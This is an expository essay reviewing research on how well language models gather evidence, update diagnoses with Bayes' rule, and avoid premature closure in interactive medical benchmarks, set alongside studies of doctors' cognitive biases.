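To measure how well an agent asks questions, researchers need a record of the facts it could have found. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, a paper from January 2026, introduces EviMed, which has 1,000 cases, 200 from each of five sources ranging from exam questions to rare diseases. GPT-5-mini split every case file into single facts. A simulated patient holds the facts about symptoms and history and reveals at most two per answer, while a second module holds the examination and test results. The agent has up to 16 turns to ask questions, order tests and make a diagnosis.

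Because each answer comes from numbered facts, a program can count how many the agent has obtained. If *E* is the set of relevant facts and *Ê* the set that the agent collected, the Information Coverage Rate is

ICR = |*Ê* ∩ *E*| / |*E*|.

The researchers ran ten models in this form and compared the results with the models' full-information scores. The table averages the five sources.

| Model | Full information (%) | Own questions (%) | Coverage (%) |
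|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.0 | 56.8 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.9 | 40.7 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 70.8 | 46.5 | 56.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 67.2 | 45.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.1 | 32.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0 | 29.8 | 49.6 |
| Meditron3-8B | 37.9 | 12.9 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 22.3 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9 | 26.5 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.1 | 16.9 | 46.9 |

Average diagnostic accuracy fell from 52.8% to 33.0%. The reported drop of about 20% is in percentage points; in relative terms, the models lost more than a third of their correct diagnoses.

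GPT-5-mini is the clearest case where choosing a model by its static score would be a mistake. With all the facts supplied, it beat DeepSeek-v3.2 by four points and GLM-4.6 by eight. When it had to ask for the facts, it fell behind both by about five points, and its coverage was lower than theirs. Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra medical training, also did slightly better than the original model on complete cases but far worse when it had to ask.

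GPT-5 diagnosed well from little evidence, and better than the Qwen2.5 models, which gathered more. Within the Qwen2.5 family, increasing model size from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters nearly doubled the interactive score but added only 2.5 points of coverage. The larger models apparently improved mostly at reasoning and only slightly at choosing what to ask.

The researchers conclude that success generally rises with coverage, but across the ten models in the table the correlation between the two is only about 0.25, and it turns slightly negative without Meditron3-8B. The full-information score has a 0.94 correlation with the interactive score, a close match like those in the earlier comparisons across a wide range of models. Coverage is more helpful for explaining how much a model loses, since the two models with the lowest coverage lost the largest shares of their full-information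 scores.

### Failing to seek a fact and failing to use it

An agent can reach a wrong diagnosis because it never obtained the decisive fact during the conversation, or because it had the fact and drew the wrong conclusion. These failures need different fixes, but a final score does not distinguish them. The score may not even show whether a correct diagnosis came from good questions or luck. Huang and colleagues found that on MediQ, another interactive medical test, a 30-billion-parameter model answered roughly 60–70% of cases correctly from the opening information alone.

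One solution is to ask for a diagnosis at several points. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) does this with VivaBench, whose physician-reviewed cases come from published case reports. The model questions and examines the patient, gives a provisional diagnosis, then orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. In a separate run, it receives the whole case. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six models, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 17% of cases at the provisional stage, 35% at the final stage and 69% with full information.

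The tests the model ordered therefore helped, but when it had to gather the information itself, it missed about half of the cases it could diagnose from a complete file. The correct diagnosis was often missing even from its top five final diagnoses, which included it in only 48% of cases, compared with 86% when the model had full information. As with *Hx2Dx*, memory of published cases may explain some of this gap.

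VivaBench also scores what the model requests. Precision is the share of requested information that was relevant, and recall is the share of relevant information that the model requested. Most models had higher precision than recall, so they asked sensible things but left a lot out. They were worse at choosing tests than at asking questions, and ordered genetic tests that nothing in the case called for.

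Chiu and colleagues used a language model to sort failed cases by cause. It classified 348 as poor hypotheses, 291 as stopping too early and only 90 as inadequate investigations. These categories overlap, which the separate counts don't show. If the diagnosing model never includes a disease among its hypotheses, it will not order the test for it, and the failure could reasonably be classified as either a poor hypothesis or an inadequate investigation.

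A more direct method is to supply the missing facts and see what happens. In *DYNAMICDX* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), models watch short videos of 71 real patients with neurological problems such as tremor. The models ask their questions in one turn, order tests in the next and then give a diagnosis. The answers and test results come from the same fixed chart, which also includes plausible results for tests the real doctors never ran, so that the existence of a result doesn't point to the disease.

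The five models diagnosed between 22.5% and 46.5% of the patients correctly. On average they obtained only about a fifth of the decisive results, those that had supported the real diagnosis or excluded an alternative. When Li and colleagues replaced the models' chosen tests with the decisive ones, accuracy rose to between 73.2% and 93.0%. The models could interpret these results well enough but had mostly failed to request them. These higher scores are somewhat inflated because the models, much as in a vignette, had no irrelevant results to sift out.

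Li and colleagues also replayed the last turn of each consultation with parts swapped between two runs, one in which the model had the video and one in which it did not. Putting the test results from the run without video into the run with video lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, while swapping the patient's answers in the same way lowered it by 0.3. The video therefore helped mainly by leading the models to order better tests. The charts contained answers to few of the models' questions, so the small effect of swapping answers does not show that taking a history is pointless.

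Models also often fail to use the facts they have. When Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished game of Twenty Questions, stronger models named the target more often, even though none of the models had chosen the questions. In the chest-pain benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that in 45% of failed cases the same model also failed when given the entire record, so better test selection alone would probably not have prevented those failures. Often the model had focused on one striking finding, such as an abnormal laboratory value, and neglected the history.

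### REFINE

In the MediQ experiments, directly prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse, according to *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026). In *MEDDxAgent* (2025), Rose, Hung and colleagues instead had a coordinating model set goals for each round of questions and revise the list of diagnoses between rounds. They reported gains of more than ten percentage points with 2024 models.

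REFINE, the remedy that comes with EviMed, adds a checker. One model collects information until it rates the evidence as sufficient. A second step organises the findings into a summary, and a third proposes a diagnosis. The checker then tests whether the summary supports that diagnosis. If it doesn't, the checker identifies what is missing, perhaps a test that would rule out a dangerous alternative, and sends the first model back to the patient. The loop ends when the checker finds that the summary supports the diagnosis or the turns run out.

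With REFINE, GPT-5-mini's average success rose from 40.7% to 51.5%, and its coverage from 39.8% to 56.4%. The checker accounted for less than half of the gain in success. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* also reports results for two simpler strategies. In one, the model writes down its reasoning before each action. In the other, which is REFINE without the checker, the model also does this, but it diagnoses from an organised summary after the conversation ends. The table gives average success over the five sources.

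| Model | Baseline (%) | Reasoning before each action (%) | Reasoning and summary (%) | REFINE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40.7 | 46.4 | 51.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.2 | 34.3 | 37.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 21.4 | 24.1 | 26.6 |

The checker itself added 0.5, 1.8 and 2.5 points. For GPT-5-mini, it raised coverage by another 4.5 points with almost no effect on diagnosis, so most of the extra facts were unnecessary. With Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, REFINE raised success by 4.3 points over the baseline while coverage fell by 4.1 points. The method is also slow, taking about 16 times as long per turn as the baseline in a timing run with Qwen2.5-7B.

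REFINE worked best when different models took different roles. With Qwen2.5-7B collecting the information and GPT-5-mini doing the rest, success reached 58.2% and coverage 63.9%. Both figures were higher than either model achieved alone, and success was slightly above GPT-5's baseline. With the roles reversed, success was 27.1%. A small model that readily generates questions can evidently do the interviewing if a stronger model identifies the missing information for it and makes the diagnosis.

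### What a coverage score rewards

Low coverage is not a fault in itself, because EviMed counts nearly every fact in the case file as relevant, whether or not it bears on the diagnosis. A normal result for an unimportant test counts as much as the finding that determines the diagnosis. An agent could raise its coverage score by working through a standard checklist with every patient, without being penalized for the extra tests.

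EviMed's prompt tells the doctor agent to gather sufficient information in as few turns as possible. GPT-5 roughly did so on the exam cases, using 7.4 turns on average. It found 31% of the facts and diagnosed 78% of the patients correctly, the best result of the ten models. Llama-3.1-8B found 48% of the facts on the same cases but diagnosed only 57.5% of the patients correctly.

Experts may need few facts because they know which ones matter. In DynamicDx, one neurologist worked through the same 71 videos and charts as the models and diagnosed 35.2% correctly, second only to GPT-5.6-luna's 46.5%. The neurologist asked 4.6 questions and ordered 3.1 tests per patient, fewer than any of the models, and obtained 18.5% of the decisive results, less than three of the five models did. This is only one person, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that gathering more of the evidence means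 better practice. Similarly, in the chest-pain results, Lingshu-32B retrieved 75% of the available evidence, the most of any model, but had the lowest average grade, while Qwen3.8-27B retrieved 52% and had the highest.

Low coverage can still be a warning. On EviMed's two hardest sources, successful diagnoses had higher coverage than failed ones under every strategy examined. A model that reaches the right answer from a third of the facts may also be relying on what is common, which would make it less reliable for unusual patients. GPT-5's success fell to 37% on the rare diseases, although it would have diagnosed 75% of them from the complete files.

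Better measures assess whether the agent obtained enough information and how efficiently it did so. VivaBench's precision score falls when an agent requests everything, and the chest-pain benchmark charges for each test. Huang and colleagues go furthest with their "final sufficiency" measure, which records whether the collected facts leave only one possible answer. A program can check this exactly in a logic puzzle. Medical cases are harder to score because several different sets of facts can justify the same diagnosis, and experts may disagree about which facts are necessary, so any list of required questions is partly a matter of judgement.

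## Revising a diagnosis as findings arrive

When a finding comes in, a doctor has to decide how far it should move her estimate. Bayes' rule gives the correct amount. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A 20% chance of a heart attack is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio,

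where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the finding is if the condition is present than if it is absent. For the invented patient with chest discomfort, the ratios for a heart attack are:

| Finding | Ratio if yes or positive | Ratio if no or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pain on exertion | 3.5 | 0.38 |
| Pain after meals | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Troponin | 18 | 0.11 |

Suppose the patient says the pain comes on with exertion and also after meals. The odds become 0.25 × 3.5 × 0.67 = 0.58, a probability of 37%. A positive troponin test then multiplies the odds by 18, raising the probability to 91%, while a negative one lowers it to 6%.

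The order of the findings does not affect the final estimate, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. If the doctor hears about exertion first, her estimate goes from 20% up to 47% and then down to 37%. If she hears about meals first, it goes down to 14% and then up to 37%. A doctor or a model that reaches a different final estimate when the same findings arrive in a different order has made a mistake in at least one update.

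This calculation treats the findings as independent given the condition. Suppose the patient says that he gets the pain when he climbs stairs, and later that he gets it when he runs for a bus. The second answer adds almost nothing, but multiplying by 3.5 twice would give 75% instead of 47%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), in which a language model estimates the ratios and a formula combines them, describes this over-counting and a rough correction, which is to raise each ratio to a power below one. If two answers are exact duplicates, the correct power is one half. The full solution is to work out each ratio given everything already known. The order of the findings still makes no difference, because P(*o*<sub>1</sub> | *s*) P(*o*<sub>2</sub> | *s*, *o*<sub>1</sub>) and P(*o*<sub>2</sub> | *s*) P(*o*<sub>1</sub> | *s*, *o*<sub>2</sub>) both equal the probability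 of seeing the two findings together.

### Anchoring and distortion in doctors

People often fail to update this way. The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn showed that the order of evidence can make people give too much weight to what came early (primacy) or late (recency), as *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises. Doctors worry most about anchoring, which means giving an early impression too much weight when later evidence arrives.

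Anchoring seems to be very common among beginners. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (Prakash, Bihari and colleagues, 2017), two specialists reviewed videos of 70 sessions in which first-year doctors treated a simulated emergency. They saw anchoring in 75.7% of the sessions, and it was associated with slower diagnosis. The doctors still reached the correct diagnosis in 85.1% of sessions, so anchoring delayed the diagnosis more often than it prevented it. Anchoring was also associated with premature closure, but some of that link came from the study's questionnaire, because one of its two items for premature closure was a tendency to anchor early on a salient feature.

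Misleading details lower diagnostic accuracy. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) diagnosed written cases significantly less accurately when the text contained a striking feature that pointed to the wrong disease.

Olga Kostopoulou's experiments with British family doctors test the mechanism more directly. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2016) describes the method. In one case, a patient is short of breath from either heart failure or chronic lung disease. The opening description includes three findings that point strongly to one diagnosis, which the researchers choose at random for each doctor. The doctor then receives four more findings one at a time, each chosen because it supports both diagnoses equally (a likelihood ratio of about 1), and marks on a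 21-point scale which diagnosis each finding favours. A control group rates the same findings under conditions that keep them from leaning towards either diagnosis.

Doctors in the main group have distorted a neutral finding if they rate it as more favourable to their leading diagnosis than the control group does. Nurek and Kostopoulou call this effect well established in medicine and in many other kinds of choice, but how it works is less settled. When researchers gave doctors a separate scale for each diagnosis, they found reliable evidence that the doctors marked down the trailing diagnosis, but not that they marked up the leading one. Nurek and Kostopoulou then had 50 doctors think aloud, and found that the type of scale changed how often the doctors spoke against the trailing diagnosis.

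Small errors in reading findings compound. Suppose a doctor is 75% sure of heart failure and reads each of five neutral findings as if its likelihood ratio were 1.3 (an invented figure). Together, these readings multiply her odds by 3.7, about as much as a "yes" to the exertion question, and she ends up 92% sure without having learned anything. Her final estimate also depends on the order in which findings arrive, because a different first impression could have led her to read the same five as evidence against heart failure.

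### The script concordance test

Medical educators test this skill with the script concordance test. Each item gives a short scenario, a hypothesis and one new finding. The candidate marks how the finding changes the hypothesis on a five-point scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Examiners compare the answer with an expert panel's answers and usually give credit in proportion to how many panellists chose it. If six out of ten panellists say +1, three say +2 and one says 0, these answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points.

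Liam McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such items from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. They first described the benchmark in the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* and published it in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists). Of the ten models in the published version, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The best models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

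The models, especially those trained to reason at length, also gave too many extreme answers. They often changed the probability of a diagnosis after a finding that should have left it unchanged, treating a likelihood ratio near 1 as if it were large or small.

The informative comparison is between these scores and those of doctors who took the same test. The preprint's contrast with the much higher scores that models get on multiple-choice exams means little, because panellists disagree with each other about the answers. In the example with ten panellists, that disagreement means a typical panellist would earn only 77% on the item.

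Panel scoring has deeper problems. The points on the scale have no defined numerical meaning, so two doctors who both know that pain after meals has a likelihood ratio of 0.67 could reasonably mark it −1 and 0. Scoring also favors cautious answers, since an unsure candidate can collect partial credit by staying near the middle, while one who has the direction right but chooses +2 may get little or nothing. Some of the models' lost marks may therefore come from their style of answering. The panel's majority may also be wrong about a finding, and checking that would require measured likelihood ratios, which the test does not use.

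Mehandru and colleagues wrote a sequential version with 194 real emergency cases, in which evidence arrives in steps and every diagnosis on a short list gets a new rating at each step. Two emergency physicians gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, and a third had to settle the differences. Expert panels are also expensive. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners Using AI-Generated Script Concordance* describes an attempt to replace the experts with language models. This may help in teaching, but using it to test language models would be circular.

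The emergency cases also allow a comparison between staged and complete evidence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model ranked the correct diagnosis first. For the last column, the models also saw the physicians' written reasons for their ratings.

| Model | All evidence at once | In steps | In steps, with physicians' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 61.9 | 70.1 | 88.1 |
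| GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 69.6 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6 | 68.0 | 79.9 |
| o4-mini | 58.8 | 65.5 | 77.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking | 62.4 | 64.2 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.3 | 63.4 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.2 | 62.4 | 81.4 |
| Phi-4 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 77.3 |

Seven of the eight models did better when the evidence came in steps. Only the staged form made them rate and rank every diagnosis along the way, which may have improved their reasoning. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models do badly in sequential tasks just because information arrives piece by piece. The models did not have to request any information in these cases, and their scores did not show the drop of 10 to 40 points that is usual in interactive tests.

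Mehandru and colleagues take the gains in the last column as a sign that the models struggle to revise beliefs rather than lack knowledge, but acknowledge that the physicians' reasons may have pointed the models to the most relevant diagnosis. The final rankings are further evidence of a gap between the models and the physicians. The two physicians' rankings had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, while the best model's had a correlation of 0.63 with the physicians' consensus. Longer reasoning did not narrow the gap. GPT-5.2 Thinking updated no better than plain GPT-5.2, and Claude 4.5 Thinking was slightly worse than its plain version at keeping the list in the right order. Claude 4.5 Thinking also changed its ratings far more often, with 737 non-zero updates against 418 for the plain version.

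### Twenty-one models on 29 unfolding cases

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, published in April 2026, Rao, Esmail and colleagues reported a much larger difference between early and late reasoning. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case began with the patient's history and continued through examination and laboratory results. Along the way, with the whole conversation so far available to it, the model answered questions in five categories: differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous reasoning. The researchers ran every case three times, with web search and any optional reasoning setting switched off, and medical students graded the 16,254 responses.

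HealthDay (2026) reported that every model had a failure rate above 80% for the differential diagnosis and below 40% for the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the researchers' hospital group, put it more strongly in its press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, writing that every model "failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis" in over 80% of its attempts.

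That wording is stronger than the scoring supports. The questions were select-all-that-apply, and Rao and colleagues counted any answer that was not fully correct as a failure. A model failed if it named only five of six plausible conditions, or if it named all six plus a seventh that was not in the answer key. With partial credit, accuracy on the differential was about 75%, according to Peter Attia MD, a physician's website that reviewed the study.

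Suppose an all-or-nothing rule applies to a question with six options, and the model judges each option correctly 75% of the time, independently. It gets all six right in 0.75<sup>6</sup>, or 18%, of cases and fails in 82%. If it judges each option correctly 92% of the time, it fails in 39%, so a 17-point gap in accuracy per option becomes a 43-point gap in failure rate. The real questions varied and the errors were surely not independent, so this example only shows how large the rule's effect can be.

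A substantial gap remains without the rule. In the researchers' statistical model, accuracy on questions about the differential was 21 points lower than on questions about the final diagnosis and 8 points lower than on questions about choosing tests. The models really were weakest at the start of the case, but they usually got most of the list right.

Rao and colleagues conclude that language models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers, whereas clinicians preserve uncertainty. The failure rate can't establish this, because a model that names only one disease counts the same as a model that lists too many. The study also provides no evidence for the comparison with clinicians, since no clinicians answered the questions. The two emergency physicians often disagreed over ratings, so it would be useful to test how many doctors would reproduce the manual's lists exactly.

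The study also introduced a summary measure, the PrIME-LLM score. It plots a model's accuracy in the five categories along five spokes, joins the points into a pentagon, and divides its area by the area for a perfect model. With accuracies *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>5</sub> in order around the chart, this works out as

score = (*a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>3</sub> + *a*<sub>3</sub>*a*<sub>4</sub> + *a*<sub>4</sub>*a*<sub>5</sub> + *a*<sub>5</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub>) / 5.

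Scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, while plain accuracy ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90. Most of the wider spread comes from multiplying accuracies together. Squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, a spread just as wide. Rao and colleagues argue that the wider spread is an advantage because the score penalizes uneven performance, but the models ranked almost identically on the two measures (rank correlation 0.98). The score also depends on which categories are on neighbouring spokes. A model with 50% in two categories and 100% in the other three gets 0.65 if the weak categories are neighbours and 0.60 if they are not.

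Other evidence, however, suggests that models can diagnose well early on. Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview 76 real emergency cases at three stages, and the model matched or beat the doctors at each (Narang, 2026, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*). Its lead was widest at triage, the quick first assessment, where it scored 67% and two attending physicians scored 50–55%. The physician allenlimd notes in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the difference was no longer statistically significant by admission. The two studies are compatible because a model can include the right diagnosis early on without reproducing a textbook's complete list of alternatives.

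Staged tests like these can show something about how a model updates its diagnosis, which a single vignette can't. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) tells graders to mark belief updating as not applicable when the model sees only one static snapshot. But staged tests don't measure inquiry. Rao and colleagues gave the models the next batch of information even if they had failed the previous step, much as the NBME's sequential item sets do. In a real consultation, there would be no troponin result if the model never thought of a heart attack, but in a staged test the model would still receive the result and could then easily name the right diagnosis.

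### Stated probabilities against Bayes' rule

Researchers can test updating more directly by asking a model for a probability, changing one input and measuring how much the probability changes. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) did this with the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At several points in each stay, a model estimated the patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours, once from the current data alone and once with its previous estimate also provided.

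Seeing the previous estimate made the main model, Qwen3-8B, less accurate in 46% of comparisons and more accurate in 30%. The average error rose by 3.6 percentage points, and it rose in all eight models that Zeng and Zhang tried, which were small open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B was also barely better than guessing at the task. In pairs where only one patient would need a ventilator, it ranked that patient higher about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stronger models might use their earlier estimates better.

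Zeng and Zhang then kept the patient data fixed and replaced the previous estimate with a number they chose. Increasing that number from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points on average. They treat this as a harmful dependence on earlier beliefs, but how much the estimate should change depends on what the number represents. If it summarizes earlier evidence that is no longer in the model's input, a Bayesian should rely on it heavily. For example, with new evidence that triples the odds, a prior of 10% should become 25% and a prior of 90% should become 96%, a difference of 71 points. If the number adds nothing to the patient data, the difference should be zero. The rise in errors when the input included the models' own estimates is therefore better evidence of a fault than the 26-point increase.

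Qwen3-8B usually updated its estimate in the right direction. The estimate rose in at least 97% of cases when the researchers made a patient's breathing measurements worse, and fell in at least 87% when they made them better. Strong worsening added 45 points, while strong improvement removed 26. Some of this asymmetry may be correct, since equal changes in a measurement need not have equal and opposite likelihood ratios. Information with no bearing on breathing left the estimate unchanged, which is better than the script concordance results would suggest.

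Order effects are the cleaner test because recognising a mistake doesn't require likelihood ratios. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a language model and a standard statistical method the same observations in different orders. The statistical method always reached the same final state, but the language model did not.

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,050 medical case reports into sequences of single findings. After each finding, the model either waited or chose irreversibly among ten diagnoses. The researchers shuffled only the findings that came before the evidence first singled out the right answer. Across nine open-weight models, the new order changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases.

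An agent that applies Bayes' rule perfectly could show this effect too, if it can choose when to stop. Suppose an agent stops as soon as either diagnosis for the invented patient reaches 85%. If he mentions meals first, the probability of reflux rises to 86% and the agent diagnoses reflux. If he mentions exertion first, neither diagnosis has reached 85% after both answers, so the agent orders a troponin test. A positive result raises the probability of a heart attack to 91%, and the agent diagnoses a heart attack.

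Feng and colleagues' data suggest that something like this happened often, and that the order of the findings affected the models' decisions much more than their beliefs. They also measured the probabilities that each model gave to the ten diagnoses. In runs that had not stopped early, these were nearly the same for both orders once the evidence was sufficient, but the final outcomes still often differed. Part of this difference may be instability, since adding a repeated finding led to a different next response from adding irrelevant text in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, although neither contained anything new.

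### Training models to update

The design of language models doesn't rule out good updating. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cites experiments by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra in which small transformers, the type of network behind language models, came very close to the exact Bayesian answer after training on controlled tasks. These tasks are far simpler than diagnosing a patient, but the results show that a network can learn the calculation from examples.

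Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights to a traveller with fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller preferred. Each preference has five possible values, so there are at most 625 kinds of traveller, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly.

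Linlu Qiu and colleagues had earlier trained two copies of the same model, Gemma-2 9B, one on the traveller's true choices and the other on the recommendations of the Bayesian program, which are sometimes wrong because the program has to guess from limited evidence. The copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program in 84% of cases, against 69% for the other copy. The untrained model's agreement was close to the 33% expected by chance. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained copy.

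The copy trained on the program's guesses also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the program, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the program's last choice 17%. For the copy trained on true choices, the figures were 48% and 26%. Tsvilodub and colleagues found estimates of the traveller's preferences in the internal activity of both copies, and these were more accurate in the copy trained on guesses. When they moved that copy's estimates into the copy trained on true choices, its recommendations improved, but not to the level of the copy trained on guesses.

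A model learns less from correct answers than from a program's guesses, because the evidence in the early rounds doesn't yet determine the correct answer. Training on correct answers teaches the model to commit to choices that nothing so far supports. The program's guesses show what is reasonable to believe at that point. A medical question whose answer key is a single final diagnosis has the same limitation as training material, because it doesn't show what a doctor should have thought halfway through.

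## Premature closure in human diagnosis

A doctor partway through a case has to decide both what to believe and whether to keep gathering information. Calling a decision to stop premature requires some idea of how much information would have been enough. That depends on how harmful the possible mistakes are and how burdensome it would be to investigate further.

After the invented patient with chest discomfort says that his pain comes on with exertion and also after meals, the probability that he is having a heart attack is 37%. We assume a loss of 50 units for missing a heart attack, 5 for treating him needlessly for one, 0.5 for a troponin test, mostly because of the wait, and 0 for a correct decision.

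If the doctor sends him home now, she loses 18.4 units on average (50 times the unrounded probability). If she treats him at once, she loses 3.2 on average, because there is a 63% chance that he has reflux. If she tests first, there is a 36% chance of a positive result. She would then treat him, with a 9% chance that the treatment is needless and an expected loss of 0.4. After a negative result she would send him home, with a 6% chance that he is having a heart attack and an expected loss of 2.9. Adding the price of the test gives

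0.36 × 0.4 + 0.64 × 2.9 + 0.5 = 2.5,

so she should test. A stop is premature if some available next step would lower the expected loss by more than the step costs, going by what the doctor knows at the time. By this standard, sending him home now is badly premature. Treating him at once is also premature, but only by 0.7 units.

The same calculation shows when to stop testing. After a negative troponin result, the expected loss is 2.9. Even a perfect test could at most eliminate that loss, so no further test that costs more than 2.9 is worth ordering. After a positive result, the expected loss is only 0.4, so a second troponin test, which costs 0.5, would not be worth ordering.

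Stopping early is therefore sometimes right. With these losses, the troponin test is worth ordering only if the probability of a heart attack is between about 2% and 44%. Below that range the doctor should send the patient home untested, and above it she should treat him at once. If the patient had mentioned only exertion, the probability would be 47%, and the average loss would be 2.7 units for treating at once and 3.0 for testing first. Asking about meals first would reduce the average loss to 2.3, assuming the question itself adds no loss, because a "yes" would lower the probability into the range where the test is worth ordering. Skipping the meals question here would be a mistake, even though it provides very little information in bits.

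Whether the doctor was right to stop testing does not depend on how the patient turns out. Of 1,000 such patients sent home after a negative test, about 58 will be having a heart attack. If every remaining test costs more than 2.9 units, the doctor was right to stop in all 58 cases. But a later reviewer who read only those 58 records would see only that the doctor accepted a diagnosis of reflux and stopped looking.

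### One hundred diagnostic errors

Much of premature closure's reputation as a leading cause of diagnostic error comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005). The researchers collected 100 errors involving specialists in internal medicine, using voluntary reports, hospital quality checks and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety of the errors had injured the patient, and 33 patients had died. For each case, the researchers reviewed the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed everything that seemed to have contributed.

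The researchers judged that seven of the 100 cases were nobody's fault. In the other 93, they found 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Faults in the system, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, contributed to 65 cases and faults in the doctor's thinking to 74, so 46 cases involved both. Premature closure was the single most common cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon. But because there were about six factors per case, premature closure could be the most common without being decisive, or even present, in most of the errors.

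Graber and colleagues defined premature closure as no longer considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Other definitions, such as the one in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025), describe it as accepting a diagnosis without sufficient information. One doctor might order every useful test but never reconsider her first idea, while another might keep three diseases in mind but skip the test that would distinguish them. The first has closed prematurely under Graber's definition and the second under Awanzo and Thompson's, so they need different help.

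A collection of errors also has no comparison group. If doctors stop considering alternatives just as often when they are right, finding this habit in most errors is weak evidence that it causes them. Prakash and colleagues' recordings of simulated emergencies suggest that this could be a real problem. The two specialists who reviewed the videos saw premature closure in 55 of 70 sessions (78.6%). The junior doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57 sessions, so at least 42 of the 55 sessions with premature closure ended in the right diagnosis.

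### Labels applied after the outcome

Reviewers find more cognitive biases in a doctor's reasoning when the outcome suggests the diagnosis was wrong. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, gave 37 physicians eight written accounts of a doctor working up a case and asked them to pick out the biases from a list. Half of the accounts ended with an outcome implying the diagnosis was correct, and half with one implying it was wrong. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often after a bad outcome.

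The reviewers also disagreed about which biases were present. Their agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zwaan and colleagues had recruited them from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they were already familiar with the subject. But the cases were deliberately ambiguous, and reviewers might agree more about a blatant error.

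Training can improve agreement. Prakash's two specialists studied published examples, scored ten practice sessions together and discussed their differences, and afterwards they agreed well on every type of error except overconfidence. But two trained raters can agree on a label and both be wrong about what caused the error, and knowing how the case ended can influence them both.

A better method is to record what people look at before they diagnose. In *Diagnostic errors by medical students* (Braun, Zwaan and colleagues, 2017), 88 students in Munich each worked through eight computer cases of breathlessness. They could open the history, the physical examination and ten kinds of test result in any order, as often as they liked, and the software logged every screen they opened. They then explained each diagnosis in writing. The students got 304 of 704 diagnoses wrong.

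In about a third of the wrong diagnoses, the student had never opened a screen with important information. The researchers compared the logs with the written explanations and attributed only 10% of the errors to premature closure, although leaving a screen unopened can look like it. They attributed 24% to poor skills, such as misreading an electrocardiogram, and 16% to missing knowledge. Students nearly always opened the chest X-ray but often skipped the less familiar lung function test, which they needed for one of the cases, and a student who doesn't know what that test can show has no reason to open it.

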